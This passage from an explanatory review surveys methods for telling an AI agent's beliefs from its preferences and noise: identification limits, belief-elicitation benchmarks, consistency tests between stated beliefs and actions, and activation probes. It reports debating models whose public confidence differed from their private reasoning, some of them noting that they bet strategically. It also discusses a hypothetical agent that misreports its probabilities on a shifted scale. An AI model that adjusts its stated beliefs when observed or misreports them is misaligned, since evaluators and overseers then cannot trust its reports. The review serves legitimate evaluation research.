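| Weight on each dollar lost if it works | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Expected cost of running, as the agent weighs it | 35 | 35 |
| Expected cost of stopping, as the agent weighs it | 40 | 40 |

The two agents make the same choice at every price, but they deserve different grades. Running the machine when stopping costs $40 wastes $23.2 on average. That whole amount is inference loss for the agent with the odd belief and choice loss for the agent with the odd preference.

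The same construction works for any belief that gives every state a positive probability. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the general method, which replaces the belief with another such belief and multiplies the value of each outcome by its state's old probability divided by the new one. Each product of probability and value stays the same, so expected values do too.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that money is worth the same in every state. Tsakas gives an example where that is implausible. A man is paralysed and may recover. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. If it is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, because they can enjoy it together, she thinks the chance is 82%. Leonard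 Savage, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, admitted that the problem was serious but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Varying the evidence helps in some cases. An agent that ignores the alarm puts the probability of a fault at 0.3 whether or not the alarm sounds, so it underestimates the risk after an alarm and overestimates it after a silence. No fixed set of preferences explains both errors. Varying the evidence does not help if the agent understands the alarm perfectly but wrongly thinks that only 12% of machines are faulty. That agent would put the probability at 0.35 after an alarm and 0.03 after a silence, and in both cases it would make the same choices as an agent with exact posteriors and the odd preference in the table.

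Tsakas proposes asking about a second fact, one that the person has no stake in once the first is settled. Suppose the husband joins a trial in which he has an equal chance of getting a drug or a placebo. Whether or not he recovers, his wife doesn't care which one he got. Her bets on which one he got, placed separately for recovery and paralysis, therefore reveal her beliefs about it. The two answers, weighted by her probabilities of recovery and paralysis, have to average 50%, and only one pair of probabilities makes them do so. Bayes' rule then gives her probability of recovery on the placebo, which is what she believed before the trial.

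This method replaces a doubtful assumption about preferences with a more plausible one. However, it also assumes that the wife updates by Bayes' rule, and evaluators often want to find out whether an AI agent does that. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, suggests correcting for other ways of updating, which takes more data.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a broader result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Even if an observer knows what an agent would do in every situation, every possible goal fits that behaviour when combined with a suitable way of pursuing it, including any biases and false beliefs. For example, an agent that runs the machine after an alarm may want to avoid losses and reason badly, or it may want breakdowns and reason well.

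Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this. One of the simplest is that the agent's goal is to do exactly what it does. Another explanation, hardly more complicated than the sensible one, reverses both the goal and the way of pursuing it, so that an agent good at avoiding losses becomes one that wants losses and is perfectly bad at getting them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about the agent's goal or reasoning that cannot be derived from behaviour alone. In a simulated world, the experimenters can tell the agent its goal, and they know how they score it, but neither guarantees that the agent has adopted the goal.

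### Estimating all three from choices

Real agents are also inconsistent, so an evaluator has to estimate noise as well as beliefs and preferences. Helzner uses a standard model, called softmax, in which the agent usually but not always picks the option with the higher expected utility. With two options:

odds of choosing the better option = exp(α × difference in expected utility)

The parameter α is the agent's sensitivity. When α is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, the agent picks the better option more reliably. Helzner fixes the utility scale by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. In the factory after an alarm, stopping the machine has an expected utility of 0.60 and running it has 0.37. An agent with the exact posterior and a sensitivity of 10 would stop the machine 91% of the time.

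Helzner proves that if the expected utilities are known and not all equal, the choice probabilities determine α. If the expected utilities are unknown, the choice probabilities in a single problem determine only the product of α and the difference in expected utility. For an agent that believes 0.45, the expected utilities of stopping and running differ by only 0.05, but with a sensitivity α of 46 it would also stop the machine 91% of the time.

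The estimates of α are good when there are many different problems and the starting assumptions are reasonable. In 50 simulated tests, Helzner's 90% intervals for α contained the true value 45 times. The estimates of beliefs and utilities were much less precise, and their errors were correlated. The model multiplies beliefs by utilities, so a change in one can almost cancel a change in the other.

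Gambles with stated odds should help, because the agent does not have to form its own beliefs about the odds. Helzner proves that a sufficiently varied set of such gambles determines the utilities, given unlimited data. But in simulations with 50 choices, replacing half of the ordinary choices with such gambles narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only 0.8%. Doubling the ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by 27%.

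Observing more choices among the same items may not reveal an agent's beliefs. Helzner applied the model to two older LLMs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose between insurance claims to investigate and between gambles on urns with partly unknown contents. The model of their beliefs had 64 free parameters for the claims and 96 for the urns. Each task used 30 items, which allow at most 29 independent comparisons of expected utility, too few to determine the beliefs however many choices are observed. In the urn task, the model also cannot distinguish an agent that avoids unknown odds on principle from one with pessimistic beliefs or one that chooses noisily.

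Sensitivity was easier to study. GPT-4o's sensitivity fell in both tasks as Helzner raised the temperature, which makes an LLM's output more random. Claude's results were inconclusive. On the insurance claims, the smallest trend the study could reliably have detected was about 12 times larger than the one it estimated.

In a simulated world, an evaluator could put the exact posterior into the model in place of the agent's unknown belief. That makes α easier to estimate but counts errors of inference as low sensitivity. For example, an agent that believes 0.35 and always acts on that belief runs the machine after every alarm when stopping costs $40, which is always the worse option according to the exact posterior. The best-fitting α would be zero, the value for an agent that chooses at random, even though this agent follows its own belief perfectly.

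### Separating noise in inference from noise in choice

Experiments on people have made more progress by controlling how much evidence each choice depends on. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) showed participants sequences of 2 to 16 cards with stripes at various angles. All the cards in a sequence came from one of two or three decks that favoured different angles, and participants had to name the deck. The experimenters set the distribution of angles in each deck, so they could calculate the best answer for every sequence.

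Participants did worse than the ideal. They might have misperceived the angles, made errors in weighing and adding up the evidence, or been careless when making the final choice. Noise in perception or inference is added with every card, so its variance grows with the length of the sequence, while noise in the final choice is added only once and should be the same after 16 cards as after 2. The measured variance grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, so noise in the final choice could not be the only source.

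Perception alone could not explain the errors either, unless participants could barely distinguish angles 19 degrees apart. In a second experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues sometimes asked about only the last card, and found that the threshold was 2.4 degrees. When they fitted a model with all three sources of noise, inference accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second, while the final choice accounted for 5.5% and 3.2%.

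A third experiment secretly repeated sequences. A systematic bias should produce the same mistake both times, while random errors should differ. About a third of the excess variability was systematic, and the rest was random. An evaluator who sees only that choices fall short of the ideal could easily mistake that randomness for the use of a crude rule of thumb. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* therefore recommends fitting both Bayesian and rule-of-thumb models, each with and without imprecision.

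*Premature commitment to uncertain decisions during human NMDA receptor hypofunction* applied the same three-source model to people who had taken ketamine or a placebo. In both conditions, the model detected errors only in inference. The experimenters also simulated data with known sources of error and checked that their method identified them, which is a useful test for anyone applying such a model to an AI agent.

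These results depend on several assumptions:

- **Goals:** Participants want to name the correct deck, and being right about one deck is worth as much as being right about another.
- **Knowledge of the decks:** Participants know how widely the angles in each deck vary. Drugowitsch and colleagues used the true value in their model and report that misjudging it would not change their main conclusions.
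- **Form of the noise:** The noise follows a bell curve and is independent from card to card, and noise in the final choice does not grow with the number of cards.
- **Stable biases:** A participant's biases stay the same between repetitions, since a drifting bias would look like random noise. The experimenters checked for drift and found no sign of it.

The assumption about the form of the noise is quite doubtful even for people. In their review *Noise in Cognition* (2025), Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues report that human noise often has more extreme values than a bell curve would produce and is correlated over long stretches of time. They also point out that different kinds of noise can look very similar when people have only two answers to choose from. An LLM agent may read all its evidence at once, so its errors may not build up card by card.

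Even if every assumption about noise holds, the method cannot always tell an odd belief from an odd preference. Drugowitsch and colleagues' model allows for a constant leaning towards one deck. The factory agent that thinks only 12% of machines are faulty has a constant leaning towards running the machine, and so does the agent with the odd preference. More alarm readings would not reveal which was which, because both agents would make the same choices after any number of readings.

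## Experiments that ask the agent what it believes

An agent's choices alone cannot show what it believes, so many experimenters ask it. If they know the exact posterior, they can check the answer against it. They can also check whether the agent's decisions follow from the answer, because an agent can hold an accurate belief and still decide on some other basis.

### Stated beliefs and exact posteriors

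The tests in BayesBench descend from a psychology experiment of the 1960s. Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards drew poker chips one at a time from one of two bookbags with different mixtures of colours. After each draw, people estimated the probability that the chips came from each bag. Suppose the bags are equally likely, one holds 70% red chips and the other 30%, and each chip goes back before the next draw. If 8 of the first 12 chips are red, the probability that they came from the mostly red bag is about 0.97. People tended to revise their estimates too little, which Phillips and Edwards called conservatism.

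Samanta and colleagues gave similar tasks to seven open LLMs with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the coin task, a model sees 100 flips of a coin of unknown bias, one per message, and predicts the next flip at each stage. It answers A or B, one of which stands for heads, and the experimenters record the probability it assigns to each letter instead of asking it to state a probability. Since LLMs can favour a letter whatever it stands for, the experimenters ask twice, with the letters swapped, and average the two probabilities for heads. If a model gives heads 0.70 when A stands for heads and 0.50 when B does, its estimate counts as 0.60.

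The models usually moved in the right direction as the flips accumulated. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5, like the people in the 1960s, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The form of the question may explain some of this overshoot. An agent that believes heads has a 75% chance, and wants to predict correctly, should answer "heads" every time. It will then be right 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% if it answered "heads" three times in four. It would give the letter for heads a probability of 1 even though its belief was correct, so the letter probabilities can reflect how a model chooses an answer as well as what it believes.

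In the film-rating task, the hidden state is which of four types a viewer belongs to, such as fans of family films or arthouse classics. Samanta and colleagues fitted the types to real ratings from a public database. The model receives each type's share of viewers and average ratings for 50 films, followed by one viewer's ratings of those films, one at a time. Anonymous labels replace the titles and genres so the model cannot rely on prior knowledge of films. The experimenters repeatedly ask the model which type the viewer belongs to and how the viewer would rate one more film.

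After 20 ratings, the type with the highest exact posterior is correct 82% of the time. The Bayesian calculation predicts the further rating by averaging the four types' rating distributions, weighted by the posterior. The table gives each model's average total variation distance from the exact answer, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Model and parameters | Belief about the viewer's type | Prediction of the further rating |
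|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, 3 billion | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA 3, 8 billion | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 3, 70 billion | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The larger models had better beliefs about the viewer's type, but their predictions of the further rating were mostly worse. Samanta and colleagues conclude that better inference about a hidden variable does not reliably produce better predictions.

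The right-hand column may overstate the problem, because this measure gives confident guesses much worse scores. Suppose the exact probabilities for one to five stars are 5%, 10%, 25%, 35% and 25%. A model that has learned nothing and gives each rating 20% has a distance of 0.25. A model that correctly identifies four stars as the most likely rating but gives it 100% has a distance of 0.65. These figures are close to the smallest and largest in the column, so the larger models may have been putting too much probability on their best guess.

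The Bayesian calculation also used each type's ratings of the further film, which the prompts left out to prevent models from looking up the answer. Even a model that was certain of the viewer's type would have had to guess that type's rating from the film's anonymous features. Some of the gap is therefore due to missing information, not poor use of the inferred type. When the prompt named the model's own best guess of the type, predictions improved modestly for some models.

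The medical triage task has no exact posterior, but it gives better evidence that models fail to use what they infer. A simulated patient might exaggerate symptoms or play them down, and by mid-conversation the strongest models gave the correct reporting style a probability of about 0.80. Yet their errors in judging urgency stayed roughly flat as more messages arrived. Adding the model's own best guess about the style to the question reduced those errors for several medium and large models. These models had already inferred the style themselves, so they seem to have had useful information that they did not apply unprompted.

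All seven models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Later models can still be badly overconfident, at least about real events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five late-2025 models on 300 prediction-market questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, the best calibrated, and about 40 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, although GPT-5.2 answered almost as many questions correctly. Nobody knows the exact posterior for such questions, so the gaps show miscalibration but not how well each model used its evidence.

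Economists have a test of rational updating that doesn't require an exact posterior. Rational agents cannot predict which way their beliefs will move on average, because if they expected to raise an estimate, they would raise it now. In the factory, the probability of a fault is 0.30 before the agent listens for the alarm. It then rises to 0.63 with probability 0.38 or falls to 0.10 with probability 0.62, so the average is still 0.30. An agent that overreacts to evidence tends to move back later, so its high estimates predictably fall and its low ones rise.

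In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to five frontier LLMs. The models chose which proteins, catalysts or other candidates to test next and received results from tables of existing measurements. All the models overreacted to new data. Random errors in measuring the models' beliefs would create the same pattern, because a measurement that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, but Akke and colleagues corrected for this. Their result is consistent with the overshoot of BayesBench's larger models, and here the form of the question cannot explain the overshoot.

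### Whether choices follow stated beliefs

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) designed two tests of whether a model's decisions follow from its stated beliefs. They show a model some evidence and ask for a probability, then show it the same evidence in a separate session and ask for a decision. They then compare both answers with the truth, which the model never sees.

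In one test, an agent passes if its action adds no information about the truth beyond its stated belief. Suppose the factory agent puts the chance of a fault at 40% on 200 mornings, then stops the machine on 100 and runs it on the rest. The machine was faulty on 60 of the mornings when the agent stopped it but only 20 of the mornings when the agent let it run. The agent must have used information that its stated belief left out. Perhaps the alarm was louder on some mornings, and this affected the decision but not the stated probability. If the stated belief had included everything the agent used, the fault rate would have been about the same in both groups. The test doesn't require that rate to be 40%, so an agent can pass with a badly calibrated belief.

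The agent's preferences don't affect this test. At a belief of 40%, an agent that especially dislikes stoppages may run the machine, one that especially dislikes breakdowns may stop it, and an indifferent one may do either at random. None of them can stop the machine more often on mornings when it is faulty than on other mornings, unless they know something more than the 40%. This argument assumes that preferences depend only on the action and the state of the machine. If an agent could also like stopping machines with loud alarms, any behaviour would fit some preference.

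An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random would also pass, so Yamin and colleagues add a test of whether choices move consistently with beliefs. Suppose the agent stops the machine on 10% of the mornings when it reports a 20% chance of a fault, on 60% when it reports 40%, and on 30% when it reports 60%. No fixed preferences explain this pattern. Whether a higher chance of a fault makes stopping more or less attractive to the agent, its stopping rate should not rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as its belief increases. The experimenters don't need to know which direction the agent prefers, so even an agent that wanted breakdowns could pass.

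When there are three or more actions, the share of one action can reasonably rise and then fall as the stated probability of illness rises. For example, a doctor might defer a diagnosis most often when the probability is in the middle. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a score for how much more valuable it is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. They search for scores that make the average score of the chosen actions rise with the stated probability. An agent fails only if no such scores exist.

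They also prove that, without assumptions about utilities, no further test of stated beliefs and actions is possible. If an agent passes both tests, some approximately rational agent that truly held the stated beliefs would produce the same data.

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests in four medical settings. Two used real data, from heart examinations and a telephone survey about diabetes. For the other two, an expert in children's medicine built probabilistic models of fever and of crying in infants. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They used 200 cases per setting, with five repetitions.

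All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the information test. To measure how much information the stated beliefs left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true diagnosis from the belief alone, then from the belief and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high effort and for DeepSeek-R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal effort and 15% for Llama. They call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. That seems fair for the averages but less so for heart disease, where the reduction was 10% for GPT-5 with high effort and 22% for DeepSeek-R1.

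The models' choices moved with their stated beliefs more reliably. Nine combinations clearly passed this test, and six more were consistent with choices that sometimes stayed the same as the belief rose. Only Llama on fever clearly failed, by a small margin.

However, the models' stated beliefs were often inconsistent with one another. The probability of an illness should equal the average of its probabilities with and without some symptom, weighted by how likely each case is. The models' answers usually violated this rule by much more than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models whose decisions fitted their beliefs did not necessarily follow the rule more closely, so an agent can act on its beliefs even when they are incoherent.

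Noise may explain some of the failures on the information test. When the experimenters repeated the same question, a model's answers had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If a model's belief is really 50% but it answers 40% in one session, its decision in another session still reflects the 50%. The decision then adds information beyond the stated answer, even though the model has held nothing back.

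Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's belief as a hidden number that every answer measures with some error. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of secret roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They estimated the hidden number from the answers to one kind of question and used it to predict the answers to the other.

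For highly capable models, the predictions ordered about 80% to 95% of answer pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. A version with two hidden numbers did no better. Smolin and Wilder also found that directly stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the hidden number. At least for these models, stated beliefs seem to be a useful but noisy guide to decisions.

### When the stated number is on the wrong scale

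An agent can pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests while misreporting every probability. Suppose the factory agent always reports half the probability it believes, so it says 0.32 after an alarm when it believes 0.63, and 0.05 after a silence when it believes 0.10. The reports contain the same information as the beliefs and rise and fall with them, so neither test detects the misreporting.

It matters a great deal for dividing up a loss, though. If this agent stops the machine after an alarm, as it should, an evaluator who trusts the stated 0.32 will record an inference loss of $23.2 and a choice loss of −$23.2, even though the agent made no mistake in its inference or its choice.

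One way to check the scale of an agent's reported probabilities is to tell it when it should act. Smolin and Wilder gave such instructions in three equivalent forms. For example, a model might have to act if the probability is above one third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to take a bet at 2:1 odds. If experimenters told a factory agent to stop the machine whenever the chance of a fault was above 0.4, they could detect that it was halving its reports. When it believed the chance was 0.64, it would report 0.32 but still stop the machine, which is inconsistent with the rule.

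The most capable models responded to the three forms much more consistently than weaker ones. The weaker models' decisions sometimes followed the same underlying belief, but on a numerical scale that did not match the instructions. This check depends on the agent adopting the rule. If it does not, the evaluator again has to distinguish an odd belief from an odd preference.

### Accepting or declining work

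In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, the uncertain fact is whether the model can do a job. The experimenters collected 271 programming tasks that every model in their original group solved and 193 that they all failed. They adjusted the tasks slightly for two models released later. They arranged the tasks into 512 sequences of nine contracts, one for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all contracts were within a model's ability. A model earns $1 for correct code, loses $1 for incorrect code and gets nothing if it declines. It states its estimated chance of success and its decision in the same reply, and if it accepts, it learns the result before the next offer.

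Accepting every contract or declining every one earns nothing on average. A model with perfectly accurate estimates of its own abilities would earn 50 cents per contract. All the models overestimated their chances of success, and continued to do so after repeated failures.

The models' decisions followed their estimates. For each amount of money won or lost so far, the experimenters looked for a cut-off estimate above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs predicted nearly all the decisions. The experimenters had prompted the models to maximise expected profit, which means accepting whenever the estimate is above 50%. The models used higher cut-offs, which the experimenters interpret as risk aversion. A model with a cut-off of 70% acts as if losing a dollar matters 2.3 times as much as winning one.

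This caution raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's profits by making up for its overconfidence. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, although its stated chances of success had fallen only a little and it had become no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as before and earned roughly nothing. An evaluator who looked only at profits might conclude that Sonnet had learned to judge its own ability, when most of the improvement came from its being less willing to take risks.

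The finding that the models were approximately rational is weaker than it sounds. The experimenters also calculated a utility function from each model's cut-offs and checked that it always valued more money over less. But any cut-offs strictly between 0% and 100% produce such a function, so a model with cut-offs in that range cannot fail this check. That leaves only how well the cut-offs predicted the model's decisions as evidence. Since the experimenters chose the cut-offs that best fit those decisions, a model that accepted 95% of contracts regardless of its estimates would also look at least 95% consistent, because a very low cut-off would correctly predict every acceptance.

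The same work includes longer programming tasks in which models estimated their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, even though working on a task should make the chance of success easier to judge. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

### Correct reasons and poor exploration

An earlier experiment showed a wide gap between a model's reasoning and its actions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, a row of buttons with unknown average rewards. They asked it to follow a standard rule: score each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often, then press the button with the highest score.

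The model identified that button correctly in 87% of its written explanations, but after a correct explanation it pressed the button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% in the paper's introduction), it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. When the experimenters first made the model try every button, it did nearly as well as the rule, so the main problem was its failure to try new buttons.

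The more recent models that Akke and colleagues tested acted on their reasoning more consistently than Gemma 2, which dates from 2024. Akke and colleagues had another LLM read each model's reasoning and estimate which options the model thought best. These estimates correlated at 0.76 with beliefs inferred from the experiments the model chose.

Even so, the newer models explored poorly. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning but mostly chose candidates similar to those they had already seen. When a model had no statistical tool, its stated intention to explore was almost unrelated to how much it actually explored. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models try to explore but are bad at finding the most informative experiments. An evaluator could easily think a model had failed to act on a belief when it had misjudged which action would gather information.

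### Problems with asking

An agent's answer can depend on how experimenters present the evidence and the question. In BayesBench's coin task, the smallest Qwen model was off by an average of 26 percentage points when it received one flip per message, 15 with ten per message and 18 with all hundred at once. When a simulated person described a quarrel in conversation, models gave a lower probability that this person was at fault than when they read the same facts as a plain sequence. In the triage task, talking with an accurate patient lowered the final probability that five of the seven models assigned to the correct urgency level, by 5 to 17 percentage points. An agent's belief in a neutral test may therefore differ from its belief in the conversation where it has to act.

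Researchers who study people often pay them for accurate probabilities, using a proper scoring rule. LLMs are hard to pay, so Yamin and colleagues instead told the models that squared error would determine their score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, this changed the answers about as much as repeating the question did. Llama's answers changed by 22 percentage points, more than twice their usual variation, so at least one of its two sets of answers is a poor measure of its beliefs.

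Agents may also adjust what they say if others are listening. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) compared the confidence that debating models expressed with their private reasoning, when that reasoning included numbers. The two differed in 20.4% of cases when the bets were public, and in 9.4% to 17.6% of cases in the other versions of the experiment. The difference is modest, but some models wrote in their reasoning that they were betting strategically. In a simulation with several agents, the experimenter should therefore question each agent privately.

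Asking an agent what it believes can also change its decision. Yamin and colleagues cite experiments in which stating a belief affected people's later choices. The same could happen with an LLM, because each word it writes depends on the words before it. In the contract experiments, the model writes its chance of success immediately before its decision. A model that has just written "30%" may decline the contract to stay consistent with that estimate, even if it would have accepted without being asked. The close match between estimates and decisions is therefore only weak evidence that such estimates guide decisions in ordinary use.

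Yamin and colleagues avoid this by asking for beliefs in a separate session, but an agent may believe something different there. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, studied a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing one particular piece, and the opponent can secretly change which piece that is. The models chose a move and gave probabilities for the hidden piece in the same reply. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of pieces it had rated at least 50% likely to be the hidden one, and it was right once. Tests on isolated positions overstated performance in real games by 28.4 points for one model setup and 41.2 for another. Joshi's samples are small, but these differences are too large for an evaluator to assume that beliefs from a separate test carry over.

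A better method is to copy the agent's whole context at the moment of interest, ask the copy what it believes, and let the original continue without the question. Joshi describes MafiaScope, a tool that does this after every public statement in a game of hidden roles. The copy's answers never enter the game. In a simulated world, experimenters could also measure the effect of asking by replaying the same moments many times with and without the question, then comparing how often the agent takes each action.

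The timing of the copy still matters. Smolin and Wilder let a model begin its reasoning, split it into several copies and asked each for its belief. They found that beliefs change substantially as a model reasons. A copy made before the agent has thought about its move therefore gives an earlier belief than the one the agent acts on, while a copy made after the agent has chosen may give a belief adjusted to justify the choice.

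## Experiments that read beliefs from a model's activations

Asking an agent what it believes can change its decision, and the answer may be noisy or on the wrong scale. Some experimenters therefore look for the belief in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while choosing an action.

### How to train a probe

An LLM processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Anything that influences the agent's next word has to pass through them. But they are unlabeled, so nobody can tell by looking which of them, if any, represent the chance of a machine fault.

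A linear probe is a simple formula for reading a belief from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. To train one for the factory, experimenters would run a few thousand simulated mornings, save the activations from the moment before the agent chooses, and label each set "faulty" or "working". A program then adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. If the probe also does well on mornings it wasn't trained on, the experimenters can use its output as the agent's decoded belief.

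The probe's training labels are the ground truth, so only someone with access to it can train the probe. In a real factory, an engineer would have to open the machine every morning to get these labels. Some experimenters train the probe to match the exact posterior instead of the true state, which also requires knowing the world's true probabilities.

Training the probe corrects the agent's errors of scale, so the probe's output can differ from what the agent believes. If the factory agent believes the probability of a fault is 0.35 after every alarm, the probe still learns to output 0.63, because 63% of those machines are faulty. When the agent runs the machine, an evaluator who takes 0.63 as the agent's belief will wrongly record the $23.2 as choice loss instead of inference loss.

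A decoded belief is closer to a measure of the information in the activations than to the odds the agent acts on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) defines an "internal belief" as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can read when the model makes its choice, and does not assume that the model uses it.

### Decoded and stated beliefs in three games

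Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu trained probes on three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, while the models played games with hidden facts. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose between actions A and B. The model sees the payoffs and all past choices, but not the fixed probability with which the opponent plays A. In a version of Kuhn poker, three players bet on who holds the highest card from a deck numbered 1 to 20, and each player sees only their own card. In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word that one of them, the chameleon, does not know. The chameleon tries to work out the word while the others try to identify the chameleon.

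The experimenters compared beliefs decoded from the models' activations with the models' answers to direct questions about five facts: the opponent's probability of playing A, an opponent's card, the secret word, the chameleon's identity, and the Nash equilibrium of the simplest game (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone). The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones for every fact except the secret word. For the secret word, the experimenters did not train a probe but measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each word.

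Both methods did poorly on harder inferences. In one variant of the simplest game, the opponent was one of two types, and the prompt described how often each type would play A. When those rates also depended on whether the round was red or blue, accuracy at identifying the type fell below 0.65 (guessing would score 0.5). Accuracy fell in the same way with a small neural network, which is a more flexible probe, so the simplicity of the linear formula does not fully explain the drop.

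The comparison between decoded and stated beliefs favours the probes. Each probe for the opponent's strategy learned from 2,600 games with known answers, while the models answered without that training. A model that always reported half the probability it believed would score worse than its own probe, even if its answers contained the same information. Fitting a correction to the stated answers on the same 2,600 games would make the comparison fairer.

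### Whether the model or the probe did the inference

A probe can also be accurate because it does the inference itself. The prompt lists the opponent's past choices, and the activations may simply contain a copy of that list. A probe that tallies the copied choices would estimate the opponent's strategy quite well, even if the model never did.

Sobotka and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of linear formula on the raw game information: the payoffs, past choices, round number and, where relevant, descriptions of the opponent's possible types. This formula predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did. It predicted the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type no better than chance, while the probe stayed well above chance. No weighted sum of the raw information gives those two answers, so the model must have done some of the computation needed to reach them.

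It is harder to tell how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the model and how much from the probe itself. A large network computes many combinations of its inputs, and a probe with thousands of weights can pick out the useful ones even if the model never combined them into a belief. Another check by Sobotka and colleagues makes this less likely. It penalizes the probe for the examples it needs before it becomes accurate. Even with that penalty, Llama's activations reduced the information needed to specify the opponent's type by 46%, though the reduction for gpt-oss was only 17%.

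Other researchers use different controls. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard one, in which experimenters also train the probe on words with random labels. If the probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, it is probably memorising words. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies questions about cause and effect, requires the probe's answer to reverse when experimenters reverse the causal direction in an otherwise identical question. In the factory, experimenters would change "the alarm sounded" to "the alarm was silent" and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

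A control model can show that a test is too easy. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses a probe trained on the exact posterior to test whether a model tracks a hidden variable that switches among eight states. In the part of each text before the first switch, the probe worked equally well on a control model that had seen the eight states just as often, so its success there is not evidence that the model can follow the switches.

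### Drift away from Bayesian updating

A probe can read an agent's belief after every step of a game without interrupting the game, so experimenters can check each update as well as the final estimate. In the factory, the alarm is four times as likely to sound when the machine is faulty as when it is working, so each alarm should multiply the agent's odds of a fault by four, whatever the agent believed before. The logarithm of the odds should therefore rise by the same amount with each alarm.

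Sobotka and colleagues compared the changes in decoded beliefs with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. Early in the simplest game, the two matched fairly well in direction and size. By round 10, the correlation between them had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the decoded beliefs were changing too little. In poker and The Chameleon, the correlation fell that far by the third turn.

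The result is cleanest in the simplest game, where the required step comes from the opponent's true strategy. In the other two games, the players were LLMs, and the experimenters calculated the required step from the probabilities those LLMs gave to their possible moves. The calculated steps were inexact because the LLMs always made their most probable move.

The probe might also cause some of the drift, but at least part of it seems to come from the models themselves. Beliefs usually become more extreme as evidence accumulates, so a probe that cannot output very extreme probabilities would make late updates look too small. However, the models' stated beliefs, which involve no probe, also drifted. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted too, but more slowly.

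### What better use of the decoded beliefs would earn

For 1,000 instances of the simplest game, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the action with the highest expected payoff under each decoded belief and compared it with the model's own play. Acting optimally on the decoded belief would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games.

That percentage exaggerates how badly the models played. The experimenters scored a model by the probabilities it gave to A and B, so a model that gave 99% to the better action would still score higher by giving it 100%. Because there were only two actions, the 95% is roughly the share of games in which the decoded belief pointed to the better one.

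Llama's play captured 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice. If the stakes were equal in every game, that would equal choosing the better action 67% of the time. Acting on its decoded beliefs would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement. Some of the loss came from a preference for the letter A. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was the best response, Llama gave B a much lower probability. Llama still preferred A when the experimenters swapped the labels.

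Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models convert beliefs into actions poorly. However, the hidden fact in this calculation is the opponent's strategy, and the formula trained on raw game information estimated it almost as well as the probe did. Llama certainly failed to use information in its prompt, but it may never have estimated the opponent's strategy from that information. In that case, the loss came from a failure of inference rather than a poor choice of action.

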